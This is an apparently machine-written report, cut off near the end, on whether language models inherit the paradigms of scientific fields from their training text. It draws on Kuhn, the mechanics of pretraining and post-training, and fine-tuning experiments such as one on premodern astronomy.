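# Whether language models inherit the paradigms of human knowledge, and how to test for it

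## What would it mean for a language model to inherit a paradigm?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. Much of the writing on science, medicine or economics in such collections first passed through reviewers, editors and textbook authors. Researchers have spent years measuring the prejudices that models pick up from this material, such as the association of nurses with women. A broader claim is that models also inherit the paradigms of human knowledge. A paradigm is the set of assumptions, exemplary problems, methods and standards that members of a field share, which together determine what counts as a good question and a good answer.

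In October 2025, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong wrote that language models "don't just inherit individual biases, but also entire paradigmatic structures". The contributor argued that the paradigms of every field have already shaped the human knowledge a model learns from, so the model takes in both their strengths and their blind spots. The contributor gave the example of people who rate a model's answers during training. They often check facts against "reputable" websites but rarely question those sites' own institutional filters.

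The post offers a hypothesis without data to support it. The contributor called the post exploratory and reported low confidence in its specific formulations and moderate confidence in the general problem. The contributor also suggested a set of questions to put to models, but as a teaching device, and did not claim that they would produce valid results. The key term in the hypothesis has long been disputed.

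### Kuhn's account

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn observed that in their everyday work, scientists seldom test the basic theory of their field. They take it for granted and work on the puzzles it leaves open, such as measuring a constant more exactly or extending a law to a case its discoverer never treated. Kuhn called this normal science. Each puzzle comes with an expected range of answers, and when a result falls outside that range, colleagues usually blame the scientist before they blame the theory. Scientists working this way often fail to see phenomena that don't fit the theory. Kuhn thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because people who don't need to argue about foundations can study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt.

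An anomaly is a result that the accepted assumptions cannot explain. In Kuhn's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises it, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can, and only an accumulation of troublesome ones threatens the paradigm. Kuhn's history of combustion shows how slowly this can happen. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning body gives off a substance, phlogiston. Some of their predecessors already knew that metals gain weight when roasted. This now seems to refute the theory, but chemists then did not always take weight as the measure of how much matter a body contains, and a reaction that could change a body's colour and volume might also change its weight. The weight gain became a pressing problem later, as chemists used the balance more and Newton's theory of gravitation persuaded them that added weight meant added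 matter. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on gases.

Kuhn called such a loss of confidence a crisis. A crisis may end in a revolution, in which the field adopts a rival paradigm, as chemists adopted Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen. Kuhn denied that proof settles these contests, because the two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Phlogiston chemists, for example, had an answer to why the metals are so alike, a question that Lavoisier's successors stopped asking.

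In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn renamed the whole set of commitments that members of a field share a "disciplinary matrix" and described four of its parts. The first is symbolic generalisations, the formulas that members use without dispute, such as *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). These are hard to revise piecemeal because they work partly as laws and partly as definitions. To accept Ohm's law, for example, physicists had to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance". The second is metaphysical commitments, beliefs about what the world consists of, such as the belief that heat is the motion of the small parts of bodies. Kuhn grouped these with looser models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, because both supply the analogies that a field will accept as explanations. The third is values, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, which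 members share but weigh differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected it to be resolved in time.

The remaining part, exemplars, mattered most to Kuhn. These are the solved problems that every student of a subject works through, such as the inclined plane or the pendulum. Knowing the formula is not enough to solve them, because *f* = *ma* is more a template than a law, and it takes a new shape in each case. For a freely falling body it becomes

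*mg* = *m* (d²*s*/d*t*²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *s* the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ it becomes

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* (d²θ/d*t*²).

Students commonly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but still could not do the problems at the end. Kuhn concluded that students learn how a formula applies to nature by doing problems, and that no list of rules fully replaces this practice.

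Margaret Masterman, in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book, including a myth, a textbook, an analogy and a way of seeing. She admired Kuhn's work, though several other contributors to the volume her paper appeared in, Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, were hostile to it. She sorted the senses into three groups: metaphysical (a set of beliefs), sociological (an achievement that a community recognises and builds on) and constructs (an actual book, instrument or worked analogy). She complained that Kuhn's critics had attacked only the metaphysical kind. In the sociological sense, a paradigm is a set of habits that lets people solve problems, even before anyone has a theory.

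Kuhn, who gave Masterman's count of the senses of "paradigm" as twenty-two, replied that most of the differences were inconsistencies of style. Once he had removed those, two uses remained, one for the whole constellation of a group's commitments and one for the exemplar. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, reports that he later regretted the broader use, which stretched the word to cover "the whole bloody tradition".

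The claim about language models needs the broader sense of "paradigm", since "entire paradigmatic structures" can hardly mean a handful of solved problems. But the looser the word, the easier it is to find a paradigm in any answer. Kuhn wrote about the natural sciences and, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, did not see the same pattern of development in sociology or philosophy. Some of the fields most worth testing a model in, such as economics, have long had rival schools. Kuhn conceded in his postscript that each competing school in an unsettled field has its own paradigm, so a test in such a field needs to find out which school's paradigm a model has picked up.

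### Telling a paradigm from a bias

"Individual bias", the other half of the contrast, can mean the prejudice of individual writers, which reaches the model through what they wrote. It can also mean a single tendency in the model that a tester can state and measure by itself, wherever it came from. If nearly every author in a collection writes of engineers as men, that habit belongs to a whole society, but a tester can still measure it in a model with one number. From here on, this report uses the second meaning, because testers can see a model's answers but not what the people who wrote its training text were thinking. Under this definition, a gender stereotype and a habit of anchoring on the first number in a question are both individual biases.

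Kuhn's account suggests four marks by which a test could recognise something larger:

- practitioners share it across a field;
- its parts hang together, so that changing one disturbs the others;
- it settles what counts as evidence;
- the people who work within it do not see it as an assumption.

Earth-centred astronomy is a good test case. Ptolemy gave it its classic form in the second century, and it remained the dominant view until after Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun. Over many centuries, Ptolemy's successors shared a problem, the small gaps between the predicted and observed positions of the planets, and a tool, a system of circles riding on circles. When they found a gap, they adjusted a circle. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death.

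The parts also depended on one another. Kuhn argues that a fixed position was part of what people meant by "earth", so they couldn't accept that the Earth moved and leave their other ideas unchanged. The change altered the meaning of "motion" and required a new physics. It also reclassified other bodies, such as the Moon, which went from being a planet to being a satellite.

Kuhn gives several examples of how a paradigm can affect what evidence scientists notice. The best involves the doctrine that the heavens never change. He writes that Western astronomers first saw change there in the half-century after Copernicus published. Using instruments as simple as a piece of thread, some found that comets pass through regions supposedly reserved for the unchanging planets and stars. Chinese astronomers, whose cosmology allowed for celestial change, had recorded new stars and sunspots centuries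 earlier. Kuhn asks whether the timing could be an accident. It suggests that the doctrine kept Europeans from seeing these changes, but does not prove it.

A paradigm's assumptions can be invisible even to people who can state and defend them. To people who called Copernicus mad, the assumption that the Earth stands still was so basic that a moving Earth was close to a contradiction in terms. Scholars could still state that assumption and argue for it, because Aristotle had offered proofs. But for a very long time, working astronomers did not treat a wrong prediction as a reason to doubt it. This kind of invisibility shows more in what people do than in what they say when asked.

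A model that writes "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer has a stereotype, but not necessarily a paradigm. Many people share the association, and many of them don't notice it, so a test can't identify a paradigm just by showing that a view is common and unexamined. It is more useful to test whether the view is connected to the model's other beliefs and affects what the model counts as evidence. For example, a developer might train the model to write "they" for the nurse and find no change in how it describes nursing or what it says would show that a treatment works. The stereotype may still belong to a larger framework of beliefs about men, women and work, but a test would have to show that connection, for example by finding that correcting the pronouns also changes the model's answers about pay or careers.

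### Where a model's answers come from

Training has two main stages, and a field's assumptions could enter at either. In pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token the author actually wrote. For a text of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the usual measure of error is

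*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

which grows when the model gave a low probability to what came next. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats the step over the whole collection. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this as induction from particulars. Each bit of new data alters the model a little instead of refuting it, and the end product is a vast number of probabilistic laws that link a stretch of text to its likely continuation. Nowhere in the process does the model face a choice between theories. If it acquires a field's assumptions, it does so roughly as Kuhn's student acquires the pendulum, from a great many worked cases and few stated rules.

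Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start by training the model to imitate example answers. People, or other models, then rate competing answers to the same question, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers and score them directly. A pretrained model can continue a question in the voice of a textbook, a crank or a medieval scholar, and post-training makes some of these voices much more likely than others. The LessWrong contributor's worry about raters and their reputable websites concerns this stage.

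As a result, a model can give explanations that it doesn't give by default. Its default is the framework it states or assumes when the prompt names none, and a framework is available if the model can use it competently on request. Asked why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, a current model will explain that the Earth overtakes Mars as both circle the Sun. Asked for Ptolemy's explanation, it will describe circles upon circles around a resting Earth. Both accounts are available, but the Sun-centred one is the default. The wording of a prompt can change which framework the model uses, even without naming a theory. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) reports that a modern model could already slip into premodern astronomy before any special training on old texts. The paper also separates an answer's frame, the explanatory machinery it uses,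 from its stance, its position on the disputed point. For example, an answer may use celestial spheres to explain what we see without ever stating whether the Earth moves.

Modern models are trained on the losing side of many old arguments, so a model's ability to explain a rejected or minority framework is little evidence about whether it has inherited a paradigm. The claim has to be about which framework the model uses by default. Simon Willison (2024) relayed a complaint by the researcher Jeremy Howard that whenever he tried to explore something slightly against accepted opinion, models "always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs". This is one user's impression of the models of 2024, and the behavior he described could also come from caution or from the accepted belief being right.

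### Can a model hold a paradigm at all?

The main doubt about whether language models inherit paradigms is conceptual, and testing cannot entirely remove it. Kuhn defined paradigms for communities. He wrote in the postscript that a paradigm governs "not a subject matter but rather a group of practitioners", and that the group may number a hundred people or fewer. Its members have had similar educations and read the same literature. They judge one another's work, train their successors, and ignore those who cling to an older view. A language model has no successors to train and no professional standing to lose. It might therefore reproduce a paradigm's vocabulary and stock explanations without holding the paradigm, just as a library of medieval astronomy contains arguments for a stationary Earth without believing them.

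Language models change frameworks easily, which adds to the doubt about whether they inherit a paradigm. Kuhn compared a scientific revolution to the moment when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit, but he added that scientists, unlike people looking at the drawing, cannot switch back and forth at will. A model can switch between frameworks within a single conversation if the user asks.

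Two of the replies to this objection come from the original debate about paradigms. Kuhn proposed to discover a community's paradigm by watching how its members behave, and he did not expect converts to report directly that they now saw the world differently. A test can observe a language model's behaviour too. And if Masterman was right that a paradigm is basically a set of problem-solving habits, then belief matters less. A model that always sets up a problem in one school's terms without being told to, and handles awkward results as that school would, has a good part of what the word "paradigm" covers.

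Holding a paradigm in Kuhn's sense includes defending its standards. Kuhn's scientists resist an anomaly because they trust that their paradigm will eventually solve it. A model that dismisses the same anomaly may only be continuing text in which people usually dismiss such things, and its answers alone may not reveal the difference. In a weaker sense that avoids this difficulty, a model inherits a paradigm if, by default, it applies a field's connected assumptions, including its standards of evidence, to questions that did not call for them. Experiments can test whether a model does this, though the definition leaves open whether the model is committed to anything.

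## How could a field's assumptions pass from text into a model?

A field's assumptions could enter a model through the choice of training text, the training to predict that text, or later training on ratings and rewards. This section covers prediction first because it determines what a model does with whatever text it gets.

### Learning the proportions of the text

Suppose that at some point in a text, a share *q*(*y*) of authors would continue in way *y*, and the model gives that continuation the probability *p*(*y*). The model's average error, called the cross-entropy, is

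*H*(*q*, *p*) = −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) = *H*(*q*) + *D*(*q*‖*p*).

The term *H*(*q*) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The term *D*(*q*‖*p*), the relative entropy, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the proportions of the text. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) says this is what makes a language model good.

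Take two rival frameworks for explaining recessions, A and B, and suppose that 90% of the texts that might follow a certain question use A. If the model gives A the probability *p*, its average error is

−0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*).

The error is lowest where 0.9/*p* = 0.1/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.9. With natural logarithms, the error there is 0.33. It rises to 0.47 if the model gives A a probability of 0.99, and to 0.69 if it gives both frameworks equal probability. Prediction training thus penalises a model for understating the minority framework's share as well as for overstating it.

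If the model drew its answers directly from these probabilities, it would use B one time in ten. But developers and users often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them, so A's share becomes

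0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99.

B now appears about once in 80 answers. At temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely option, B never appears. A framework with a large majority in the text has become nearly universal in the answers, although the model still assigns it a probability of 90%.

This calculation assumes that the model picks its framework in a single step, but temperature acts on one token at a time, and authors can word the same framework in many ways. Suppose authors who use A open with one of ten words, each equally often, and those who use B always open with the same word. Each of A's words then has a probability of 0.09, against 0.10 for B's. At a temperature of 0.5, A's total share falls from 90% to 89%, and at temperature 0 the model always uses B. Low temperatures therefore favour uniform wording as well as popularity, which would help a school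 whose textbooks all use the same terms.

So far this explains only a preference for A, but a paradigm has connected parts. Resnik's account of how models generalise suggests how they might learn the connections. A model can link two terms that almost never occur together if both occur with a third. In Resnik's example, the word "outnumbered" connects *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Similarly, the opening of an economics paper often reveals the author's school, which helps predict the terms, evidence and objections that follow. A model that has learned a school's assumptions as a set should predict the paper better than one that has learned them separately. This explains only why a model would learn to recognise each school, and which one it uses for a neutral question still depends on their proportions in the training text.

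### What never reaches the training text

Those proportions are shares of text, and they can differ greatly from the share of experts who hold a view or the weight of evidence behind it. Much of what a model learns about a science comes from text that reviewers, editors and textbook authors have already filtered, but some of the most important filtering leaves little written record.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, once sent a few of them a physics professor's paper attacking their standard type of detector. One respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists chose not to pursue it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author, or any similar article by the same person. The author had few scientific accomplishments,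 and the paper and its journal cited a small circle of people. The style seemed wrong to them, and they recognised the paper as another attack on relativity, a type that physicists had long since lost interest in. Collins himself added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this judgement mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. But they concede that models might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. A model can learn from text which journals physicists cite, what an author has published and whether a group of papers mostly cites itself. It is much less likely to learn why physicists ignored a particular paper, because they seldom publish their reasons. A model could therefore learn which work a field takes seriously without learning why, and this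 would resemble an assumption that people in the field no longer notice.

Silence could also have the opposite effect, leaving a model with claims that experts reject. Opponents of relativity run their own journals and a preprint server, which outsiders can have trouble telling from mainstream ones. If this material enters the training text and no physicist has answered it, the model is trained on the claims without the objections. By contrast, experts have rejected the supposed link between vaccines and autism in print many times. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models about the link in April 2025, every model denied it, and most mentioned the discredited study behind it. The written rejections may explain this, although Collins and Thorne note that developers could also have corrected the answer by hand.

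Practitioners can also know how to do something before it is written down. Early builders of one type of carbon dioxide laser who worked from circuit diagrams put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Scientists did not widely describe the difference in terms of the lead's electrical properties until later. A model trained before then would have had the diagram but not the knowledge needed to build a working laser. This seriously limits what a model can learn from text if, as Kuhn thought, scientists learn much of a paradigm through practice.

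Text contains many famous solved problems, and some models have applied the standard solutions where they don't fit. Collins and Thorne report a test by Nikhil Anand based on Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat in a closed box may be alive or dead. Anand told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%. Collins and Thorne also adapted the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box then doubles the chance of winning the car. In their version, the players have survived an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried in April 2025 advised switching, while all ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might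 prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne expected models to cope with the puzzle once people had written about it. The mistake resembles a student recognising a textbook problem too quickly, but a popular puzzle is much narrower than a field's whole framework.

Repetition can make a shared view look better supported than it is. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) illustrates this with an invented example about military spending. Three collections of text all contain the same four arguments for raising it and the same two against. Four more arguments against raising it appear only once each across the collections. Counting each argument once gives four for and six against, but a model that learns from every occurrence is trained on 12 for and 10 against. Criticism of a dominant framework could be at the same disadvantage if textbooks all repeat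 the standard case while the critics each make a different point.

Developers then apply filters of their own. They remove duplicates, which should reduce the problem, though reworded copies are harder to catch. They also remove toxic material and adjust the balance of languages. Some score web pages by how closely they resemble reference works such as Wikipedia and discard the low scorers. If such a filter kept 80% of the pages that use framework A but only 40% of those that use B, A's share of the text would rise from 90% to about 95%, and the ideal predictor's estimate would rise with it. The filter could instead raise B's share if B's supporters write mostly in academic journals and A's mostly on personal blogs.

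Scholten and colleagues suggest that models could slow down a paradigm shift, because a theory may remain in many textbooks long after it has been refuted. They call this an exploratory prediction. Their example is a preference for the Big Bang over the Big Bounce, a rival theory of the universe's origin. This example is weak because nobody has refuted the Big Bang, so a model that favours it may be following the evidence.

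### What raters and fact-checkers reward

In post-training, developers usually balance the reward for highly rated answers against a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal solution to this trade-off:

*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*βr*(*y*)) / Σ *p*(*z*) exp(*βr*(*z*)).

Here *p* is the pretrained model's probability for an answer, *p*′ is the new probability, *r* is the reward, and the sum runs over all possible answers *z*. A larger *β* puts more weight on reward and less on staying close to the pretrained model.

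This formula can turn a small majority among raters into a strong default. Suppose a pretrained model uses A and B equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. A common method of converting preferences into rewards would make A's reward higher than B's by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If *β* is 20, the trained model would use A in about 98% of its answers. Dierking and colleagues observed the same tendency when they trained models towards one side of disputes over cultural values.

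Raters can have this effect even if they have no opinion about the frameworks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers the pretrained model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In the simplest case, the reward is exactly log *p*(*y*) and *β* is 1. The formula then squares each probability, and 0.9 again becomes 0.81/0.82. This preference would have the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, except that training would build the effect into the model. Using LLM judges, which are models that score other models' answers, may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which such judges also preferred text they found easy to predict.

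The extent of this narrowing varies in practice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to choose evenly among several options, post-trained models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that some models gave more varied answers than the humans they were meant to match.

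The LessWrong contributor worried more specifically that raters treat "reputable" websites as the standard of truth. The best-known document on this is a spreadsheet that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, made for gig workers helping to train Anthropic's Claude. Business Insider found it in July 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, it listed more than 120 permitted sites, including those of Harvard, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, reports that Anthropic said it had not known about the list.

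The list shows that workers drew on established institutions, but it is weak evidence that they used those institutions to decide what was true. It also barred more than 50 sites, including those of Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley, and no one would exclude those two as disreputable. According to Tom's Guide, the most likely reason was copyright.

Published research on automatic fact-checking describes a source-based standard more clearly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a program splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against evidence it retrieves. If the evidence supports *F* of the *T* claims, the main part of the reward is *F*/(*T* + 1). An answer with ten claims scores 0.82 on this part if nine are supported and 0.45 if five are. The rest of the reward depends on detail and relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats this method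 and another that gives an all-or-nothing reward as representative of the research.

"Supported" here means that the program found text that agrees with the claim. The program could therefore reject a true claim from a little-known school and accept a widespread error. But it checks claims one by one, while a framework also determines which claims seem worth making. Two economists from rival schools could each write an answer using only supported claims, and this part of the reward would not distinguish between them. This kind of fact-checking is therefore better suited to passing on accepted facts than to passing on a choice of framework.

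Training meant to make models more factual may not reliably reward accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested several of these methods and found that their rewards favoured length, format or brevity over accuracy. One method looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it had nothing to check against when the prompt was an ordinary question. Another gave full credit for true claims that were irrelevant to the question. These are research methods, so the results do not show how the large AI companies check facts in their own training.

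### Does the model simply copy?

Resnik comes closest to defending copying as a full explanation. He argues that harmful biases follow inevitably from the way developers now build language models. His example is three statements about nurses in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning, while the others happen to be true, and it would be wrong to use the last one to guess which guest at a party is a nurse. In Resnik's view, prediction training gives a model no basis for separating these cases, because it learns all three as patterns in how the word is used.

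This argument fits the paradigm hypothesis well, since Kuhn's shared formulas also mix law with definition. If Resnik is right, a model would absorb a field's definitions, findings and habits in the same way, with no sign of which are open to revision. But Resnik acknowledges that he has not proved that models fail to encode the distinction between them. Text offers some clues, since writers put "by definition" before some statements and argue at length over others. His argument also applies to an isolated stereotype, so it gives no reason to think that a framework's parts stay together.

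Resnik doubts that post-training can solve the problem, because it has to stay close to the pretrained model and it replaces the biases of a great many writers with those of a few raters. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) partly supports this. In three families of models, post-training left gender, profession and racial biases in largely the same places inside the network and in the same order of strength, and changed their size only modestly. But these are individual biases, and raters who see a whole answer may have more influence over its explanatory framework than over the associations of a single word.

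Scholten and colleagues argue that copying from biased text explains little, because it does not tell us which biases will appear, why they persist, or why models have some that seem to be their own. They attribute these biases to skewed samples of information combined with a model's failure to track where its information came from. One of their examples is that models associate "he" with prestigious jobs such as doctor three to six times as often as "she", a wider gap than in actual employment. But copying could still produce this exaggeration. The training text may itself overstate the gap, and a low sampling temperature can turn a 90% majority into 99% without any further bias.

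Their account raises a harder problem for the paradigm hypothesis. A model that favours whatever appears most often in its training text would favour the dominant theory in physics, economics and every other field. It would seem to have inherited dozens of paradigms when it had only one bias. To distinguish this bias from inherited paradigms, a tester would need to know whether the model also applies each field's standards of evidence.

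Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) provide some evidence on this point in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A score of 1 means equal weight. GPT-4o scored 1.09 without any reading material. After it read the abstract of a review that found strong loss aversion in people, its score rose to 1.79, although the review described the tendency as disproportionate. With the full paper, it scored 1.52. An abstract reporting almost no loss aversion lowered the score to 1.04. Qwen's scores moved in the same direction, but much less.

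In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih described to the models how people had supposedly responded to a series of coin-toss bets. Both models shifted towards the behaviour described, and the size of the study, 10,583 participants or 43, made no significant difference. They also misinterpreted people's choices. When told that people preferred 12 units of one invented currency to 11 of another with the same value, the models inferred that people liked the first currency better, and then favoured it themselves.

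Behavioural economists treat loss aversion as a departure from rational choice, and they trust large samples more than small ones. The models adopted the reported behaviour but neither of these standards, which looks more like copying separate items than inheriting a framework. Yechiam and Tarabeih worked with prompts, however, and pretraining on millions of papers may have different effects. When the two researchers supplied the abstracts, they also told the models to answer using only that text, so the models may have been following instructions. The coin-toss experiment avoids this objection because its prompt only reported what people had done. But in a follow-up where GPT-4o judged all the bets together, the reported behaviour affected its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal, and in that case copying people did not change its expected winnings.

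## What happens when the training text is changed on purpose?

Yechiam and Tarabeih changed only the text in a model's prompt. A stronger test changes the text the model learns from and keeps everything else the same. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers rely on fine-tuning, training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts they choose. De Bernardis tried both approaches, using the astronomy that Copernicus overturned.

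### Training on astronomy from before Copernicus

De Bernardis first trained a small model with 110 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The training text was 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free books, excluding works on science and astronomy. A keyword filter then cut passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis trained a copy of this model further, mostly on classical and medieval works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*. Both versions completed each of 112 unfinished sentences 15 times, and an LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled the completions.

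Training on the old astronomy made the model write more like premodern scholars, but it did not make the model more Earth-centred. Answers that clearly favoured a central or resting Earth fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, and answers that mentioned a moving Earth fell from 8.3% to 5.7%. Ambiguous answers, which discussed the heavens without taking a clear position, rose from 41.0% to 54.8%. Answers with a hedging phrase such as "it seems" or "according to" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%.

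However, this model is too small and its answers too incoherent to show whether it has acquired a system of astronomy. The judge rated about 94% of its answers as only partly coherent. In one, the Earth "moves on its axis", but the same sentence identifies this motion with a fixed sphere. The occasional answers in which the Earth moves are also weak evidence that the model reinvented Copernicus's idea, because the general collection included fairly recent literature and a keyword filter misses indirect references.

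De Bernardis therefore repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters that already wrote fluently and had almost certainly learned modern astronomy. The fine-tuning used the same set of old texts and trained a small number of added parameters, leaving the original ones unchanged. Each version answered the same 112 prompts five times, for 560 answers per version. This time the judge labelled the frame of each answer as well as its stance.

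| Share of answers | Before fine-tuning | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern frame | 30.9% | 65.4% |
| Earth-centred stance | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Sun-centred stance | 21.4% | 2.7% |
| Earth-centred, within the premodern frame | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| Sun-centred, within the premodern frame | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Half as much training had nearly the same effect. After 500 steps, 64.5% of the answers used a premodern frame and 14.6% were Earth-centred.

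### Did the frame change, or the position?

Earth-centred answers almost never appeared outside the premodern frame. De Bernardis could therefore write their overall share as a product of two numbers:

*P*(geo) ≈ *P*(premodern) × *P*(geo | premodern).

Multiplying how often the model uses the premodern frame by how often an answer in that frame is Earth-centred gives 0.309 × 0.243 = 7.5% before fine-tuning and 0.654 × 0.235 = 15.4% afterwards. The measured shares of all answers that are Earth-centred are slightly higher because a few Earth-centred answers fell outside the frame.

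The change in frame is enough to account for the whole rise. If only the frame had changed, the result would have been 0.654 × 0.243 = 15.9%. Changing only the stance within the frame would have given 0.309 × 0.235 = 7.3%, a little lower than at the start.

This calculation depends on the starting figure for the premodern frame, which the paper gives as 30.9% in one place and 35.2% in another. The rates for the four types of prompt average 30.9%. If 35.2% is right, between 21% and 23% of the original model's premodern answers were Earth-centred, and the change in frame still explains at least four-fifths of the rise.

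A change in which prompts drew premodern answers doesn't seem to be hiding a change in stance either. Dividing the Earth-centred share by the premodern share for each type of prompt gives a rough check. The ratio fell from 35% to 31% for prompts about astronomy and from 34% to 27% for declarative prompts, and rose from 15% to 16% for direct questions. None of these changes suggests that the model became noticeably more likely to place the Earth at the centre when it used the old vocabulary.

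De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning left the link between frame and stance largely unchanged. That holds for Earth-centred answers but not for Sun-centred ones. The percentages imply that the original model gave about 173 answers in a premodern frame, of which 42 were Earth-centred and 22 Sun-centred. The fine-tuned model gave about 366, of which 86 were Earth-centred and 8 Sun-centred. The Earth-centred share of these two kinds of answer rose from about 66% to 91%. De Bernardis reports the fall in Sun-centred answers and notes that ambiguous answers mostly replaced them. But that fall is itself an important change in stance, even though the Earth-centred share of all premodern answers barely changed.

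De Bernardis also compared answers to the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. The frame changed from modern to premodern in 141 of 560 pairs, and from premodern to modern in nine. The stance changed from Sun-centred to Earth-centred in only 19 pairs, and back in two. De Bernardis takes this as a sign that the frame comes first and then limits the model's stance. The figures fit that order but cannot establish it, because training that made old vocabulary and Earth-centred statements more common in the same proportion would produce the same steady ratio without either causing the other.

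The judge also seems to have applied some labels too readily. One fine-tuned answer explains the Sun's yearly path as "due to the motion of the earth" and discusses the Earth's axis and equator. It mentions no celestial spheres or epicycles, yet the judge called its frame premodern, apparently because of its prose. The judge also labelled an answer from the original model Earth-centred, although the answer describes the sphere turning round the Earth as hearsay among "the common people".

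To address this, De Bernardis repeated the labelling with stricter instructions that old-fashioned style alone did not make a frame premodern. The premodern share then rose from about 23% to 56%, while the Earth-centred share within it stayed at 32% to 33%. Prose style therefore does not explain the main result, although it probably inflated the original figures.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. De Bernardis wrote them in a scholastic style, with openings such as "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". That was reasonable for the small model, which had learned mainly from older books, but it encouraged premodern answers from both versions of Qwen. The experiment doesn't show how the fine-tuned model would answer if asked in plain modern English why Mars moves backwards, so it provides little evidence about the model's default.

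Even so, the training text clearly passed on more than a single association. A modest amount of old astronomy changed the mechanisms a modern model used in its explanations and made the rival theory rare in them. The experiment did not test whether the model had adopted premodern standards of evidence, for example by treating a new star as something that must lie below the Moon. Qwen could already use both astronomies before fine-tuning, so the training may only have changed how often it used each. Models trained from scratch on dated text, the subject of the next section, avoid that problem.

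### Do other beliefs follow?

If the parts of a framework are connected, training a model on one part should also change others that the training text never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this with politics in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They used Claude Opus 4 to write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set of answers at a time and asked it about other subjects. An LLM judge scored each response from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning).

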